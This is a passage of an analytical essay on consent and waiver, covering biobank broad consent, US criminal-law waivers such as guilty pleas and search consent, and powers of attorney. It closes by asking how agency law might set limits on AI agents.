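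The warning that she might have refused some of the studies is unusual, because by consenting she accepts in advance that she may be helping research she would have turned down. But giving this warning doesn't entitle a biobank to be vague about what it already knows. A biobank that is planning research on embryonic stem cells and describes it to donors as "medical research" is like a researcher who mentions unknown risks while hiding one she knows about. Maloy and Bass advise researchers to disclose any type of research that could raise sensitive moral, religious or cultural issues.

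When someone proposes a new study, a review board can carry out a limited review. *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* (Fisher and Layman, 2018) describes the only purpose of this review as deciding whether the study is within the scope of the broad consent. The board is interpreting the donors' permission rather than adding its own. It usually has little to go on except the consent form, since it can't practically ask thousands of donors what they had in mind.

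The board can't override a refusal of broad consent. Maloy and Bass imagine a patient who wants to be assured that nobody will use his tissue for certain types of research. The researcher can't promise this, so the patient declines to sign, and the researcher can't use his tissue.

Suppose another patient signs, and a researcher later proposes a study that her consent doesn't cover. Maloy and Bass say that the researcher can ask her for new consent, but that a waiver from the board may be the best option if the study is important and involves many samples. The usual conditions for a waiver would apply. Even so, the patient who agreed to some research has less protection against the rest than the patient who refused all of it. This is odd on the waiver model, because she never released anyone from a duty not to use her tissue in ways the form didn't cover, so she has kept the same right against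 those uses as he has. A limit on what someone permits is supposed to work without her having to object to everything beyond it, so her silence about those uses shouldn't leave her with less protection than his clear objection gives him.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Many of them had diabetes, and from 1990 researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe, who believed it was for diabetes research. The researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of the tribe's ancestors. In 2003 a member learned about the other research at a student's presentation at the university, and the tribe sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining samples. The case never came to trial, so no jury decided what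 the donors had permitted.

The consent form said that the project was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". This wording doesn't cover research on migration from Asia, because ancestry isn't a disorder. Research on inbreeding comes closer, because inbreeding can cause disease, but a study of how closely people are related isn't necessarily a study of what makes them ill. Schizophrenia is the difficult case because it is plainly a behavioural or medical disorder, so a defender of the researchers could say the donors agreed in writing to let them study it.

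On the intention account, a donor who intended to permit only diabetes research permitted only that, whatever the form's wording. But some donors may have thought they were helping with diabetes without having any definite view about other illnesses, and it is hard to say what they intended to permit. Donors who signed the same form may also have permitted different things.

The communication account gives a similar result. If the researchers meant any disorder and the donors took them to mean diabetes, the donors are like Vincent, who agreed to "a needle" and imagined a small one. The donors permitted what both sides had in mind, which was research on diabetes.

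Manson describes a third view, on which consent is a public act, like a promise, and unspoken reservations don't count. This view seems more favourable to the researchers, since the donors signed a form that mentioned disorders in general. But Manson also holds that anyone who departs from what both sides take for granted should say so. So if the conversation was about diabetes, the researchers should have mentioned schizophrenia. The evidential account probably leads to the same conclusion. The form is evidence for a broad reading, but the conversations are evidence for a narrow one, and many of the donors spoke English as a second language. The researchers also had good reason to ask, because they wanted to study a stigmatised mental illness in a small community.

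The two sides also differed about what it means to keep someone's blood. Fisher and Layman note that some tribal communities, including the Havasupai, prohibit separating parts of the body and letting samples live on outside it or after death. To a geneticist, storing blood in a freezer for years is routine and hardly worth mentioning, but a donor with these beliefs might object to it more than to any particular study. Researchers working with a tribe can find out what its members believe about blood, whereas nobody could have guessed the patient's secret phobia of Scottish syringes.

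A more precise form would not have solved every problem. Each donor could waive only her own rights, but a study of inbreeding or migration reveals something about the whole tribe, including people who never gave blood. It is disputed whether a tribe has its own right against such research. If it does, individual donors couldn't have waived it, however many of them signed. Fisher and Layman recommend that researchers consult tribal leaders and agree on conditions for storing and destroying samples, including any blessing beforehand. International guidance has moved the same way. In *Appropriate Safeguards and Article 89 of the GDPR*, Staunton, Slokenberga and colleagues (2022) reviewed 14 legal and ethical instruments and found that community consultation was one of the main themes in how those instruments treat consent.

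### Public attitudes to donating frozen eggs

Most people aren't in the position of the Havasupai, and surveys generally find that the public accepts broad consent for donating biological material. Human eggs are a more sensitive case. Under current UK guidelines, a woman who wants to donate her surplus frozen eggs to research must hear about the specific project that will use them. She can donate only if a suitable project is recruiting when she gives them up. Otherwise, the clinic may discard them.

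For *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs to research*, Langford, Demaree-Cotton and Johnston (2026) recruited 300 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 75 who failed checks on attention or comprehension, leaving 225. Each participant read one version of a story about Jane, who agrees to donate her eggs, and then rated their agreement that her consent was valid, sufficiently informed and free, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged the three ratings.

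| What Jane hears about the studies | Does she hear that the research is approved? | Mean rating of her consent |
|---|---|---|
| Full details of the specific studies | Yes | 6.49 |
| The general area of research only | Yes | 5.79 |
| Nothing | No | 4.87 |

People preferred specific information, but most thought broad information was enough. All 73 participants who read the specific version agreed that Jane's consent was valid, and so did 67 of the 76 who read the broad one.

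The lowest rating is harder to interpret. In the first two versions, but not the last, Jane also hears that the research is approved and that this means it will be safe, fair and responsible. Participants may therefore have rated her consent lower in the last version because she knew less about the research, or because nobody had vouched for it. A fourth version, in which Jane hears only that the research is approved, would have helped separate these explanations. It would also have tested Sheehan's idea that a donor mainly needs to know about the people who will be choosing for her.

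Langford and colleagues conclude that the UK should consider moving to broad consent, partly because participants thought Jane's autonomy was better respected when her eggs went to research (5.46) than when they didn't (3.96). But in the second case, Jane had agreed to donate her eggs and had to discard them because of "technicalities" in the regulations. This shows that people dislike rules that frustrate a donor's wishes, which is some reason to relax them, but the study didn't compare broad consent with specific consent. The sample was also fairly small, and only two of the 225 participants had ever frozen their eggs. A survey can't settle whether broad consent is valid, though it is useful evidence of what people expect when they agree to it.

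### Withdrawal and control after donation

Donors can usually withdraw from a biobank, but some critics think this isn't enough. The legal scholar Timothy Caulfield argues that donors have a continuing right to control their samples and health information, and that broad consent gives them no meaningful way to exercise it. Darren Shickle, writing about blanket consent, compares the donor to a parent who has given up a child for adoption. If that comparison were accurate, the donor would have abandoned her rights rather than waived them.

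Manson agrees that the right to withdraw is much weaker than a right to control. A donor who withdraws ends the whole arrangement, usually without knowing what anyone has been doing with her sample. She can't allow the cancer studies and stop the others. But he argues that people may agree to limit their own control. Suppose someone wants to borrow a camera for a voyage across the Atlantic, where satellite calls are expensive. The borrower can ask the owner for permission that she won't revise while he is away, and she can refuse to lend it on those terms. Ordinary medical research works much the same way. If a volunteer agrees to give four blood samples and has had enough after three, she can leave the study, but she can't insist on staying in it without giving the fourth.

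This seems to show that a biobank can ask for fixed permission without wronging anyone. But the camera's owner gets her camera back in a few weeks and can look at the pictures. A donor may never find out what researchers did with her blood, and she can't withdraw in protest at a study she hasn't heard of. The Havasupai learned about the other studies more or less by accident, years after giving blood. Manson accepts that biobanks may have good reasons to publish what they are doing, such as earning public trust, though he doesn't think broad consent itself requires it. Publishing this would at least make the right to withdraw more useful.

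A donor also depends on other people to respect the limits of her consent. In April 2026, there were reports that overseas commercial websites were listing UK Biobank participants' data, with names and other identifying details removed. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this incident that reviewing researchers' applications before giving them access isn't enough. Even if a committee interprets donors' consent correctly and approves only genuine research, the data can still end up somewhere nobody approved. Inoue and Viberg Johansson don't object to sharing data abroad or with companies, but they want institutions to keep checking what happens to it, through secure research environments and records of who has used it, and to answer for any misuse.

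## Guilty pleas and police searches: waivers given before the result is known

A biobank donor gives up rights without knowing which studies will follow. Defendants in American criminal courts routinely do something similar, which lawyers explicitly call waiver. Someone who pleads guilty gives up a trial without knowing how it would have ended, and a driver who lets the police search her car may not know what they will open. Judges have therefore had to decide how much a person must know to waive a right, and how far the waiver extends if she knew little.

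### A known right

In November 1934, the authorities in Charleston, South Carolina, arrested two Marines on leave, Johnson and Bridwell, for passing counterfeit twenty-dollar notes. Two months later, on the same day, the men learned of the indictment, stood trial and received sentences of four and a half years. They couldn't afford a lawyer. When the judge asked, they said they didn't have one and were ready for trial. Bridwell conducted his own defence.

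In *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938), the government argued that Johnson had waived his right to a lawyer under the US Constitution. Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court, defined a waiver as ordinarily "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege". If Johnson didn't know he had a right to a lawyer, he didn't give it up by saying he was ready for trial. The Court said that courts should presume people have not waived their fundamental rights, and that the trial judge must determine whether a defendant has, given his background and experience. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Johnson had waived his right.

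This is what we would expect on the waiver model. The court had a duty not to convict Johnson without a lawyer, and he could release it from that duty only intentionally. But "a known right" is ambiguous, because Johnson might have known that he could have a lawyer without knowing what a lawyer would do for him. Black stressed how mysterious a trial is to a layman, which suggests that having heard of the right may not be enough.

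### What Angela Ruiz did not know

Immigration agents found 30 kilograms of marijuana in Angela Ruiz's luggage. Prosecutors offered her a standard "fast track" bargain, in which they would recommend a sentence of 12 to 18 months instead of 18 to 24 if she gave up indictment, trial and appeal. She would also have to give up her right to impeachment information, which is evidence that casts doubt on a witness, such as an informer's history of lying. Ruiz refused this term, so the prosecutors withdrew the offer. She pleaded guilty anyway and asked for the shorter sentence, but the judge refused. A federal appeals court ruled for her, holding that prosecutors must hand over impeachment information before a plea bargain, as they must before a trial, and that defendants cannot waive their right to it.

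In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected both holdings. Justice Breyer wrote that a waiver is normally valid if the defendant understands the nature of the right and how it would probably apply in her circumstances, even if she doesn't know the detailed consequences of invoking it. A suspect can waive the right to silence without knowing what the police will ask, and a defendant can waive a jury without knowing who would have sat on it.

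This is very close to the strict version of the waiver model. On both views, Ruiz has to know what she is giving up, but she doesn't have to know what she would have got by keeping it. But the Supreme Court also requires a defendant to be sufficiently aware of the likely consequences of her plea. A defendant who knew she was giving up a trial but thought she would go home that afternoon would not meet this standard.

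The case also resembles the drug trial in which a researcher hides risk C, since the prosecutors may know something relevant that Ruiz doesn't. But the researcher let her volunteer believe that she had told him about every risk she knew of, whereas the prosecutors told Ruiz that they would not give her a certain kind of information. One can therefore think that the hidden risk invalidates the volunteer's consent and still accept the ruling in *Ruiz*.

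The main criticism is that a defendant decides whether to plead guilty largely by estimating her chances at trial. Suppose she is innocent, and the only witness against her is an informer who has lied in other cases. She knows he is lying about her, but not that a jury would probably doubt him, so she may plead guilty to get the shorter sentence. Breyer answered that the prosecutors had promised to hand over anything that established a defendant's innocence, and that judges check guilty pleas before accepting them. But an informer's history of lying rarely establishes innocence, even though it makes a conviction less likely and so matters to her decision.

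Breyer's better argument is practical. Early disclosure could endanger informers and force prosecutors to prepare for trials that never happen, since at least 90 per cent of federal cases end in pleas. This may justify withholding the information, but the defendant still has to decide without it. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the usefulness of the information was irrelevant. In his view, prosecutors have to disclose it to keep trials fair, and a defendant who pleads guilty doesn't have a trial. This argument is simpler, but the defendant is still deciding whether to have a trial when she considers the plea.

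### Agreeing to whatever sentence the judge imposes

Federal plea agreements often include an appeal waiver, in which the defendant promises not to appeal his conviction or sentence, although the judge hasn't chosen the sentence yet. Justice Gorsuch writes that such waivers were rare or nonexistent forty years ago but are now common, and that the government keeps its own right to appeal.

In the medical cases, a patient who holds out her arm releases the nurse from a duty, and she can still pull her arm away. A defendant who waives his right to appeal instead promises not to use a power, and he can't take the promise back. He is still able to file an appeal, however, so the promise has an effect only if the appeals court enforces it.

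In *Hunter v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court considered when a court should do so. Prosecutors had charged Munson Hunter with ten counts of fraud, which together carried up to 300 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to one count and waived his right to appeal, except to claim that his lawyer had been ineffective. The judge read the waiver aloud and explained, "Basically you're agreeing to whatever sentence I impose." Hunter said he understood.

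Hunter got 51 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release during which he must take any mental-health medication his doctor prescribes. He had told the judge that he was willing to join a treatment programme but didn't want to be forced to take drugs. At the end of the hearing, the judge told him, apparently by mistake, that he had a right to appeal. The prosecutor started to object but decided not to.

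Hunter appealed against the medication requirement, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for his region, dismissed the appeal. It recognised only two exceptions to an appeal waiver, for ineffective lawyers and for sentences above the legal maximum. The government argued that a knowing and voluntary waiver is always binding. Most other appeals courts refused to enforce a waiver if enforcing it would cause a miscarriage of justice.

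The Supreme Court adopted the majority approach by eight votes to one on 18 June 2026. Justice Kagan first rejected the argument that the judge's slip had restored Hunter's right to appeal. Only Hunter and the government could change their agreement, and the prosecutor's silence hadn't changed it, because a waiver requires some affirmative sign. The same rule protects defendants. In *Class v. United States* (2018), a judge wrongly told a defendant that he was giving up his right to appeal his conviction, and the justices held that he hadn't waived that right by going along with this. Anna Mohr's surgeon had also relied unsuccessfully on someone's silence.

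Kagan then defined a miscarriage of justice as an obvious error that is bad enough to bring the courts into disrepute, so ordinary mistakes in applying the sentencing rules don't count. Her examples include a sentence longer than the law allows, one that takes account of the defendant's race, one that an orangutan picks out of a hat, and an order not to become pregnant. She declined to give a complete list because extreme cases are hard to anticipate, much as Hunter couldn't list the sentences he might receive. Instead, she described the kind of error that a waiver doesn't protect and left later judges to recognise it.

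The justices left it to the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the medication requirement is such an error. Law360's *High Court Revives Murder-For-Hire Plea Appeal After Hunter* reports that they have since told another appeals court to reconsider a dismissal in light of the new rule.

### Why the waiver doesn't cover an illegal sentence

Gorsuch, joined by two other justices, suggests one explanation when he asks how a defendant can knowingly accept that a judge might later break the law, when everyone expects judges to follow it. On this view, Hunter agreed to any lawful sentence the judge chose, and nobody needed to say "lawful", just as a patient having a blood test doesn't need to tell the nurse to take only a little blood.

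Thomas, the only dissenter, cites *Ruiz* and replies that Hunter's waiver was knowing precisely because the judge had told him the sentence was uncertain. This is a good reply about the sentence's length, because Hunter knew the maximum was 30 years and could take that into account, as a volunteer can accept a risk if he knows roughly how large it is. The reply is less convincing about illegal sentences, since nobody warned Hunter that he might get one. Gorsuch adds that a legal system that had to give such warnings would hardly be a legal system.

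Gorsuch's explanation also has a weakness, because it makes the limit depend on the waiver's wording. Prosecutors could add a clause expressly covering illegal sentences, and a defendant who understood it would have accepted them. Kagan's explanation does not allow this, because she treats Hunter's waiver as valid and asks whether a court should enforce it. Judges approve the plea agreement, impose the sentence and decide whether to hear the appeal, so they share responsibility for the result whatever the parties agreed.

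The waiver model can accommodate this fairly easily. A judge presumably owes both the public and the defendant a duty to sentence people lawfully, and Hunter can waive only the duty owed to him.

Thomas also objects that no statute or rule supports the new exception, and that federal defendants couldn't appeal their sentences for more than a century after the founding. Justice Barrett answers that courts have long refused to enforce some waivers. The history shows that a legal system can manage without appeals, but it doesn't follow that judges who can now correct an obviously illegal sentence should refuse to do so because the defendant promised not to appeal.

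### Rights that nobody can waive

In *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995), the Supreme Court quoted an earlier appeals court opinion by Judge Richard Posner. Posner wrote that if a defendant agreed to let twelve orangutans try him, his conviction would be invalid despite his consent, because the community requires some minimum of civilised procedure. In *Wheat v. United States* (1988), a defendant had waived his objection to his lawyer's conflict of interest. The Court held that the waiver didn't necessarily solve the problem, because courts have their own interest in proceedings that look fair.

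Some other rights can be given up after they are violated but not in advance. An employee may decide not to sue over past discrimination, but she can't sign away her right to be free from future discrimination. This difference makes sense because after the event she knows what her employer did and can judge whether suing is worth the trouble. An employer who held signed waivers from all his staff would also have less reason to obey the law. Gorsuch lists similar rules about wages and civil rights, and wonders why a defendant's right to appeal a future sentence should have less protection.

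Thomas answers that an appeal is only a procedure for enforcing other rights. An employee can agree to take discrimination complaints to an arbitrator instead of a court, even though she can't permit future discrimination. This distinction is plausible if the arbitrator can remedy the discrimination. But Hunter had also given up nearly every other way of challenging his sentence in court, though Thomas points out that Hunter could still ask the trial judge to change the medication requirement.

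The justices disagree about how many errors the new exception covers. Justice Gorsuch thinks a sentence that violates any firmly established constitutional right will almost always qualify. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by two other justices, thinks this makes the exception too easy to meet.

Gorsuch also worries that prosecutors will start asking defendants to waive objections to future unreasonable searches of their homes. An ordinary consent to a search is much narrower, but the person giving it may know much less about her rights.

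### "Sure, go ahead"

At about 2:40 one morning in Sunnyvale, California, Officer James Rand stopped a car with a burnt-out headlight. One of the six men inside, Joe Alcala, said the car belonged to his brother. When Rand asked whether he could search it, Alcala said, "Sure, go ahead," and opened the trunk. The police found three stolen cheques wadded under the back seat, and these helped convict another passenger, Robert Bustamonte.

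A federal appeals court reasoned that consent to a search is a waiver, so the prosecution had to prove that Alcala knew he could refuse. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court disagreed and held that consent only has to be voluntary, which a judge decides by looking at all the circumstances. One of these is whether the person knew he could refuse, but he can consent without knowing it. Justice Stewart's reasons were mostly practical. Prosecutors could hardly ever prove what someone had known, and requiring warnings in informal roadside encounters would be impractical. The encyclopedia entry *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte 412 U.S. 218 (1973)* explains that the justices distinguished searches from matters such as the right to a lawyer, which they did require people to give up intentionally.

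If someone believes she must let the police search her car, it is hard to call her consent a waiver. She isn't releasing the police from a duty, because she doesn't think they have one. Millum and Bromwich would say that her consent isn't valid, since she doesn't understand how to refuse. The ruling is closer to the fair transaction account, but fair treatment by the police could easily include telling her that she may say no. This warning takes one sentence, and the officer in the next case gave it and still obtained consent.

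### The paper bag

Officer Frank Trujillo overheard Enio Jimeno arranging what sounded like a drug deal on a public telephone in Florida. He followed Jimeno's car and pulled it over when Jimeno turned right at a red light without stopping. Trujillo said he had reason to think there were drugs in the car, asked to search it, and explained that Jimeno didn't have to agree. Jimeno said he had nothing to hide and gave permission. Trujillo found a folded brown paper bag on the floor with a kilogram of cocaine inside.

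The Florida courts excluded the cocaine from evidence because Jimeno had agreed to a search of his car and said nothing about bags. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, in *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the scope of consent to a search depends on what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the conversation. Jimeno had set no limits and knew that Trujillo was looking for drugs. People usually carry drugs in a container, so a reasonable person would have taken his permission to include containers that might hold them.

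Under this test, Jimeno could have excluded the bag from the search by saying so. The purpose of the search also limits the consent. If Trujillo had said he was looking for a stolen bicycle, Jimeno's permission would not have covered a paper bag on the floor.

Rehnquist contrasted the bag with a locked briefcase in an earlier Florida case. He thought it very likely unreasonable to suppose that someone who agrees to a search of his trunk has also agreed to let the police break open a locked briefcase inside it. The purpose of the search covers both containers, since either could hold drugs. The lock seems to matter because people lock things to keep others out, and because the police would have to damage the briefcase to open it. The limits of consent therefore come partly from shared norms, as they do in surgery.

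Justice Marshall, dissenting with Justice Stevens, disagreed about the norms. He argued that people expect more privacy in a container than in a car, and that a traveller with a toothbrush in a paper bag deserves as much protection as an executive with a locked case. He also argued that, on Rehnquist's reasoning, a driver who agreed to a search of her car would have agreed to a search of her body, since couriers hide drugs there too. The second argument isn't convincing, because a driver's body is plainly not part of her car, while searching a car naturally includes looking through the things in it.

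But Marshall was right that Jimeno's permission was at least ambiguous, and Trujillo could have resolved the ambiguity by asking about the bag. The majority didn't want to require a second question, partly because the community has an interest in encouraging consent. Marshall replied that the extra question would make a difference only when the driver had never meant to let the police open the bag. The majority's test, like Dougherty's evidential account, can give the police permission that the driver privately meant to withhold.

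### Waiving rights under pressure

Judges in these cases limit waivers without needing a list of what might happen. They ask what a reasonable person would have taken the waiver to cover, and they protect a core of rights that no general waiver can remove. Both methods work less well when one side can put heavy pressure on the other.

Gorsuch's example of such pressure is *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Paul Hayes, of Kentucky, faced two to ten years in prison for forging a cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty, and threatened to seek a charge carrying a life sentence if he didn't. Hayes refused and got life, and the Supreme Court approved the prosecutor's tactics. The Court had been much less tolerant in *Walker v. Johnston* (1941), where a defendant said that a prosecutor had, among other things, warned him that his sentence would be twice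 as long unless he pleaded guilty. Even if the law allows it, threatening Hayes with life in prison over an $88 forgery seems coercive, because the sentence would leave him far worse off than he ought to be.

This kind of pressure weakens the reasonable-person test because, unlike Manson's patient with the secret phobia, the people whose silence counts as acceptance are often not free to speak up. A defendant with a take-it-or-leave-it offer can't cross out the appeal waiver, and a driver surrounded by police officers may not feel able to say "but not the bag".

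The protected core avoids this problem because it covers people whether or not they had a real choice, but it is small. In *Hunter*, the Supreme Court did not consider when coercion makes an appeal waiver invalid. Kagan limited the exception to extreme errors partly to preserve plea bargaining. She reasoned that if defendants could escape their waivers more easily, prosecutors would value the waivers less and offer less for them.

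Thomas emphasises that defendants get something in return. Hunter faced up to 300 years in prison and got 51 months. But prosecutors choose the charges they later offer to drop, and Hunter gained less from the bargain than it might seem. He admitted stealing $38,648.77, which would have meant a recommended sentence of 15 to 21 months. The judge instead sentenced him for taking $488,352.25, which included money involved in the charges prosecutors had agreed to drop. This raised the recommendation to 41 to 51 months.

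## The power of attorney: authority to act without a list of acts

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, her agent, to act in her name. It may list almost none of the acts it authorises, whereas a plea agreement at least lists the rights that the defendant gives up. The agent is often a relative, not a lawyer, and the principal often signs because she can't predict what will need to be done.

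Suppose Ruth is going into hospital for three months. She signs a power of attorney that lets her nephew Tom do everything she could do herself, and asks him to look after her house and pay her bills. If a pipe bursts in the kitchen, Tom can call a plumber, although neither of them had thought about pipes. But he can't treat the document as permission to give away her savings. Ruth's permission is open-ended but still has limits, which makes it the nearest human precedent for the permission people give an AI agent.

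### Acting in someone's name

A patient who consents to a blood test uses a power to release the nurse from a duty. Ruth, by contrast, lets Tom use her powers. A neighbour who borrows her car may drive it but can't sell it, whereas Tom, if he has authority over the car, can sell it and the buyer will own it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law for American states drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, sets out the general rule that an agent's acts under the document bind the principal as if she had performed them herself. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the legal scholar DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for her.

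Tom can even waive Ruth's rights for her. If the plumber cracks a worktop, Tom can settle her claim by accepting a discount. Unlike the nurse, who is free not to draw the blood, Tom also takes on duties, including a duty to follow Ruth's lawful instructions. Ruth can generally end his authority by telling him it is over, even if she had agreed not to end it.

Exceeding consent also has different results from exceeding authority. A surgeon who goes beyond a patient's consent has still cut her, but if Tom signs a contract without authority, there may be no contract. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on international commercial law, says that such an act normally binds neither the principal nor the other party. The main exception is apparent authority, where the principal's own words or conduct have given the other party good reason to think the agent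 has authority.

The Uniform Act also protects outsiders who accept an apparently notarised power of attorney in good faith. They can rely on it even if the agent is exceeding his authority. The Act puts this risk on the principal because a power of attorney is useless if banks won't accept it. In a national survey, 63 per cent of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting one accepted, and 17 per cent reported frequent difficulty. Under this rule, Ruth could be bound by a deal she never authorised and would have to seek compensation from Tom.

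### Where authority includes a waiver

Tom's job requires him to do things that would normally wrong Ruth. Under the Uniform Act, general authority over her banking lets him withdraw her money and open her safe deposit box. He may also read messages meant for her if they concern a subject he is handling.

When Tom withdraws $800 for the plumber, the bank no longer owes Ruth that $800, because he has used her power to withdraw it. He also hasn't stolen it, because she has released him from his duty not to take her money. Ruth can grant a power or release someone from a duty without doing both. She could let a neighbour open her post and read it to her over the phone without letting him answer it. Or she could authorise Tom to sell her shares through a broker without letting him into her house.

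Ruth listed neither these waivers nor the repairs. Tom may open a letter from her insurer and tell the insurer that she is in hospital, because he needs both to claim for the damage. He may not read the diary he finds in the same drawer. The tasks he has authority to get done largely determine what he may enter, spend or disclose.

### What the principal's words and conduct convey

The standard American statement of that authority is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wishes him to do so. Under the more detailed rule on scope, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), actual authority covers acts that the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and acts necessary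 or incidental to achieving her objectives. Both parts of the rule depend on how the agent reasonably understands her words, conduct and objectives when he decides how to act.

If Tom knows what Ruth means by a word, he should go by that meaning. Otherwise, he should interpret the word as a reasonable person in his position would, given everything he has noticed about the situation. This is close to Dougherty's evidential account of consent.

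Open Casebook gives the example of someone who asks a friend to repair her brakes. She doesn't have to authorise him to use a half-inch socket or to turn it anticlockwise, just as Anna Mohr didn't have to approve her surgeon's scalpel. But she hasn't authorised him to open a laboratory to develop better brakes. An agent whose job is to drive a parcel across the country can buy petrol at the principal's expense, because he can't deliver the parcel without it.

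Contracts are harder because they can contain surprising terms. In another example, Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books for him. The seller turns out to have bullied Paul at school and slips in a clause sending any claim about the bullying to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Adam has authority to buy the books, but not to sign away Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. In a similar real case from 2018, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed a client's hospital admission form that included an arbitration agreement, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

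The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. This case seems different because accepting terms of sale is a normal part of buying shingles, whereas a person buying a book wouldn't expect to settle a childhood grievance.

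Because the test applies when the agent acts, his authority can change even though the document stays the same. If Ruth rings to say her cousin will mend the pipe, Tom can no longer hire a plumber. His authority also ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise she would no longer agree. Ploug and Holm worried that broad consent to a biobank goes out of date without anyone noticing. Under the law of agency, the agent is responsible for noticing such changes.

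Under the test, an agent may have authority to do something the principal dislikes. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands her assistant a document one afternoon. She says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. If she wanted the cheapest service, she should have told him. Because she stressed the urgency and said nothing about the price, he probably had authority to use FedEx.

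### When the agent has to ask

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask the principal what she wants. There doesn't seem to be a precise rule about when the agent must ask. Kolt notes that questions also burden the principal, who might as well do the work herself if she has to answer them all.

Tom shouldn't ring the hospital about every gas bill. But suppose the plumber says the kitchen floor has to come up, and offers to replace it with cheap vinyl or with oak at ten times the price. Ruth will live with the floor for years, Tom doesn't know her taste, and she is a phone call away. If he guesses, he will find it hard to claim he reasonably believed she wanted oak. The assistant with the urgent document had a better excuse, because his boss was busy and he had little time.

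This standard is stricter than the one in *Florida v. Jimeno*, where the police officer could open the paper bag without asking again. The stricter standard makes sense for an agent, who is supposed to pursue the principal's aims, whereas the officer was looking for evidence against Jimeno.

Tom can't ask Ruth what she wants if she has a stroke and can no longer make decisions. Her incapacity would ordinarily end his authority, but a written document can keep that authority in force, and many people sign one for this reason. Under the Uniform Act, Tom would then have to act according to her reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise in her best interest. Ruth could no longer correct him or revoke his authority, so the limits in the document would matter much more.

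### Powers that need an express grant

The Uniform Act deals with this danger by treating some acts differently from the rest. If a document lets an agent do everything the principal could do, he gets general authority over her property, banking, investments and other ordinary business. Even these words don't let him do certain things unless the document expressly says so. They include:

- making a gift of her property
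- changing who will receive the proceeds of an account or policy when she dies
- creating, changing or revoking a trust during her lifetime
- delegating his authority to somebody else

The drafters explain that these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at particular risk, so nobody should infer permission for them from general wording. Many states had already moved toward requiring specific permission. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) now contains nearly the same list. The Act further protects a principal who authorises gifts by limiting the amount per recipient, unless she changes the limit.

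This way, the drafters didn't have to list everything Tom may do, only a few kinds of act that he may not assume Ruth allows. She can still allow any of them, whereas a defendant can't agree to be tried by twelve orangutans. But she has to mention them, which makes it more likely that she has thought about them. She could still sign an express grant without reading it, as Ellen signed her consent form.

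Both rules clearly permit repairing the burst pipe. The repair is necessary for looking after the house, and general authority over a house includes repairs.

Suppose that Ruth sends her granddaughter $200 for every birthday, and one falls while Ruth is away. Under the Restatement's rule alone, Tom could send the money, because he knows about the custom and could reasonably believe that Ruth wants him to. Under the Uniform Act he has no authority to send it, because her document doesn't mention gifts. The Act blocks something Ruth would probably want, but that hardly matters while Tom can ring her and she can arrange the gift herself. If a stroke left her unable to do so, her granddaughter would not get the money.

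The Uniform Act's requirement of an express grant seems worth this drawback. Suppose Ruth has also told Tom, after a quarrel, that her son doesn't deserve a penny. Tom might sincerely conclude that she wants somebody else to receive her life insurance. Under the Restatement's rule, a court would have to decide whether that was a reasonable way to understand an angry remark, perhaps after Ruth had died. Under the Uniform Act, Tom's understanding of the remark doesn't matter, because he can't change the beneficiary without an express grant.

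But the list omits at least one very serious act, selling a home. General authority over land and buildings includes selling them, so Tom would need special wording to send $200 to a child but not to sell Ruth's home. Perhaps the drafters thought a sale less dangerous because it brings in money, but Ruth may care about her home far more than its price. The Restatement's rule protects her here, because the Uniform Act leaves the ordinary law of agency in place except where the Act overrides it. Tom can't reasonably believe that Ruth wants her house sold while she is planning to return to it. Even so, a buyer who relied on the document in good faith might be able to keep the house.

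Kentucky's judges tried to require express wording for another serious act, agreeing to arbitration. In 1998 Alma Duncan gave her daughter, Donna Ping, a general power of attorney. Years later, after Duncan had a stroke, Ping put her in a nursing home and signed an optional arbitration agreement that came with the admission papers. After Duncan died, Ping sued the home. According to the National Law Review's *Does Ping Still Pack a Punch?* (2013), the power of attorney covered property, finances and health care. In *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc* (Abramson, 2012), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that it didn't authorize Ping to sign the arbitration agreement.

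The court relied partly on an older version of the Restatement, quoted by the Kentucky Court of Appeals (2014), which limits general expressions to acts connected with the authority's main business. According to the Kentucky Supreme Court (2018), a later case turned this into a "clear statement rule", under which an agent couldn't give up the principal's right to go to court unless the document clearly said so. The US Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2017 because federal law forbids states to single out arbitration agreements for worse treatment. States can still require express wording for gifts and beneficiaries.

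### Applying these rules to AI agents

Kleinberger (2011) states the traditional legal position that a computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. If an AI agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so a user who wanted to disown something it had bought would need another argument. Several scholars have therefore considered whether the rules for human agents could supply the missing limits.

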